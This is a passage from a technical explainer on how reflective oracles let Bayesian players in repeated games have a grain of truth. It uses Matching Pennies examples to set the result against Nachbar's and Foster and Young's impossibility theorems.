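Suppose each player uses ζ as its belief about each of the others. The second property guarantees that each player has a best response in the class. The others' beliefs already give that response some weight because of the first property, so every player has a grain of truth.

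The second property follows from the comparison query, which picks a best action even when two actions tie. The first is more surprising, because it fails for ordinary programs. If an ordinary program could calculate a mixture that dominated all computable strategies, an opponent could calculate it too and always play the action to which the mixture gave the lower probability. The mixture would then give each of the opponent's actions a probability of at most about one half, so its probability for the whole sequence would shrink towards zero. Since the opponent was certain to play that sequence, no constant c would be small enough.

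An opponent with a reflective oracle can try the same trick by asking which action has the higher probability under ζ and playing the other. But ζ assigns some weight to this opponent, so the query is partly about the opponent itself. As that weight grows, the opponent becomes more like the liar machine. The oracle then has to randomise, and the opponent plays heads about half the time, as ζ predicts.

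Nobody can list exactly the programs that always produce an action, because no general method can tell which programs halt. But a reflective oracle assigns any missing probability to some action, so every program counts as a complete strategy. We can then list all programs and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on.

Priors that favour simple programs need more care, because their weights may add up to less than 1 and a program can approximate them only from below. To update its beliefs, the program for ζ must divide by the probability it gave to the history so far. Wyeth and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to give the program its own code, so it can query the oracle about those earlier predictions without running itself.

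### Bayesian players in a known game

Players who know both the game and each other's strategies have nothing to learn. Theorem 19 of the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, described earlier, shows that in this case the class contains strategies that form a subgame perfect equilibrium. With a limit-computable oracle, an ordinary program can approximate these strategies.

Theorem 21 covers players who know the game but not each other's strategies. Suppose the game is infinitely repeated with computable payoffs, and every player plays a best response in the class to the belief that each opponent's strategy is ζ. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

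In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round must eventually choose heads about half the time. Their best responses can be random because a deterministic best response may lie outside the class.

To see where the randomness comes from, suppose that after many rounds each player gives a probability of 60% to the other's actual program. The remaining hypotheses, averaged together, predict heads with probability 0.55. If player 2's program plays heads with probability s, player 1 predicts heads with probability

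0.6s + 0.4 × 0.55

Player 1 is indifferent only if this equals one half, which makes s about 0.47. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 also plays heads with probability about 0.47. No other probabilities are consistent. If player 1 always played heads, for instance, player 2 would predict heads with probability 0.82 and play tails. Player 1 would then predict heads with probability 0.22 and play tails, contradicting the assumption. The players therefore randomise, with probabilities that offset the errors in their beliefs. If the weight on the actual programs rises to 95%, the probability of heads rises to 0.497.

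The theorem leaves equilibrium selection open. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players may learn either to cooperate or to defect.

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence for Bayesian players followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Their paper is mainly about environments, and its proofs for games with several players are in Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The solution in both is that a Bayesian's optimal policy is computable with the oracle, so the class of possible environments includes those that contain other Bayesians.

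Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, conclude that the earlier paper's formulation and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem were not fully correct. The 2025 paper constructs the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs, which the earlier paper never did. It also corrects the earlier paper's claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. A player only has to give the others' strategies some weight, whatever reasoning produced them.

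### Players who don't know the game

Bayesian players can fail to converge if they do not know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies in which neither player knows the rules, or even that it has an opponent. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails while player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of player 1's sequence.

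Neither player changes its pattern of play, because each has what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, which assigns very high probability to a world where any departure from that pattern brings zero reward forever. As long as the pattern earns some reward, testing this belief does not seem worth the risk. Both priors assign the true environment a positive probability, but the players never take the actions that would reveal it.

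Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players explore. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it currently thinks each one is, instead of averaging over all of them. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs and picks again. In the example, player 1 will eventually pick a hypothesis under which always playing heads is safe, try it, and find that nothing terrible happens.

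The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough for a plan to produce its rewards. The algorithm sets the length of each trial by limiting the fraction of the total reward weight that falls on later rounds. If each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, the first 7 rounds carry just over half of the total weight and the first 44 carry just over 99%. The fraction left for later rounds must shrink towards zero as play goes on, so with these weights the trials get longer.

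Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning the expected gap between the player's future reward and the best available shrinks to zero. Both papers use this to prove their result for unknown games. If all the players use Thompson sampling over the environments that oracle machines can compute, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game with finitely many players, even if the rounds aren't identical.

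The 2025 paper adds a restriction on the hypotheses' weights, because Thompson sampling has to pick a hypothesis and may fail to pick any if the weights add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues had treated such a shortfall as unimportant when they defined their priors. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle can compute Thompson sampling if the weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. They suspect that the oracle can't do so in general without some such assumption.

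The resulting equilibrium is weaker than the one in Theorem 19. Players do not learn about situations they never reach, so their strategies need not be best responses there. The result also measures each player's performance only from its current situation. A player might destroy all its future rewards while testing a hypothesis, and its later play would still count as optimal because nothing better was left. A Bayesian player's caution, which caused the failure in Matching Pennies, would often prevent that mistake.

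### Nachbar's theorem

Before reflective oracles, several theorems had suggested that no interesting class could contain a grain of truth. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. The 2003 paper extends this result to players who randomise and only approximately maximise their payoffs.

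In the version that Wyeth and colleagues discuss, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: every random strategy has a deterministic substitute in the class, which only ever takes actions that the random strategy takes with at least some fixed probability.
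- Consistency: each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

The theorem requires that no action be weakly dominant. It therefore applies to Matching Pennies but not to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does not rule out the grim-trigger example.

The proof pairs each strategy with an opposing strategy that Nachbar calls its evil twin. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round of Matching Pennies. Always playing heads is a deterministic substitute for this strategy, and swapping the actions gives player 2 an evil twin that always plays tails. If player 1 considers this opponent possible and learns to predict it, player 1 should switch to tails and win every round, so tossing a coin is not a best response to player 1's beliefs. If the class meets the first three conditions, every strategy in it has an evil twin that player 1 considers possible, so none is a best response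 and consistency fails.

Nachbar also showed in 1997 that the problem arises for the class of all strategies that programs with coin flips can play, at least if the players care little about the future. Adding the reflective oracle removes the problem because the enlarged class violates the purity condition.

Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a program that works through a list of all oracle programs. In round t, it queries the oracle about whether program t would play heads with probability greater than one half after the current history, then plays the opposite of the oracle's answer. If program t is deterministic, the two programs take different actions in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes an action at some point that this program never takes there, so none of them can substitute for it. When the program reaches its own place on the list, it becomes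 the liar machine and plays heads with probability one half.

That program is artificial, but a similar argument explains why Bayesian players in the class have no evil twins. An evil twin of player 1 would have to predict player 1's action and play the opposite. It could ask the oracle whether player 1 will play heads with probability greater than one half, and play tails if the answer is 1. Once player 1 gives this opponent enough weight, each program predicts the other, and the oracle can answer truthfully only by making both randomise. If the opponent used a threshold of one third instead, player 1 would play heads a third of the time. The opponent would still have to play heads about half the time, so player 1 would still win about half the rounds.

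### Foster and Young's theorem

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young make no assumption about the players' priors. Their players repeatedly play Matching Pennies for prizes such as an ice-cream cone or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other values them. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play begins.

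The lopsided game from earlier, with a prize of t for matching on tails, shows the difficulty. If player 1 cares only about the current round, it is indifferent only when it predicts heads with probability exactly t/(1 + t). After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so player 1 can have at most about a million different predictions, and each creates a tie for only one value of t. If t is drawn from a continuous range, it has zero probability of being one of those values, however many rounds the players have played. So player 1 almost surely never randomises, and neither does player 2. But two players who make definite choices in Matching Pennies can't both predict each other well.

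Foster and Young extend the argument to players who plan ahead and to any method of learning from observed actions. Their theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium uses every action. If the variation in payoffs is small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The players might still choose heads and tails with roughly the equilibrium frequencies over the long run.

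The theorem does not apply to the reflective-oracle class because the class contains only countably many programs. A player's payoffs must be numbers that a program can compute, so they cannot be arbitrary real numbers from a continuous range. Each program, with its exact payoffs, therefore has a positive prior probability, and a player's beliefs can come to concentrate on the right one.

When payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, no exact value has a positive probability. So even after long experience, a player's prediction averages over opponents with slightly different payoffs, some of whom would play heads and others tails. The actual opponent makes a definite choice and, as in Harsanyi's purification, only appears to randomise.

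Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can make two actions tie exactly. The mixture ζ includes programs that never halt, and the oracle determines how their share of the probability is divided between the actions. If the programs that halt contribute 0.47 to the prediction of heads and 0.43 to tails, the oracle can assign the remaining 0.10 so that the prediction of heads is anything from 0.47 to 0.57, including the 0.5 needed for a tie.

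### Are the escapes natural?

It seems natural that Nachbar's theorem does not apply to players who can predict each other. The theorem assumes purity, which means that each randomised strategy has a deterministic substitute in the same class, as a coin toss can be replaced with "always play heads". Bayesians in this class lack such substitutes. They randomise only when their actions tie, so a deterministic substitute would have to break those ties without changing the definite choices, and no program can reliably tell a tie from a very small difference. The same limitation makes mixed equilibria possible when the players know each other's programs.

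Nachbar had identified a limitation that still applies here. If players can learn to predict each other and also have best responses among the strategies they consider possible, their beliefs must already contain something like an assumption of equilibrium. In this case, the shared oracle supplies that assumption throughout the game. The players do not know which programs they face, but they agree from the start about how each program would behave.

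Some games may not require a reflective oracle. Thomas Norman, an economist at Oxford, argues that rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, despite Nachbar's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether reflective oracles are the only good solution to the grain of truth problem or one of many.

Avoiding Foster and Young's theorem depends more on the details of the construction. Limiting payoffs to computable numbers is reasonable for players that are programs. But using the probability of programs that never halt to produce an exact tie has no obvious counterpart in real learning. Giving each exact payoff a positive prior probability may also matter little in practice. If an opponent's payoff could be any of a trillion closely spaced numbers, the players might need a very long time to find the right one, and until then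 Foster and Young's argument would describe them well. Theorem 21 sets no limit on how long this takes.

Foster and Young's assumption is also extreme, because their players must choose the better action however small its advantage. Real players might well randomise between actions that are almost equally good, so small variations in payoffs would not stop them from mixing. Neither Foster and Young's theorem nor Theorem 21 determines whether such players would learn to play an equilibrium.
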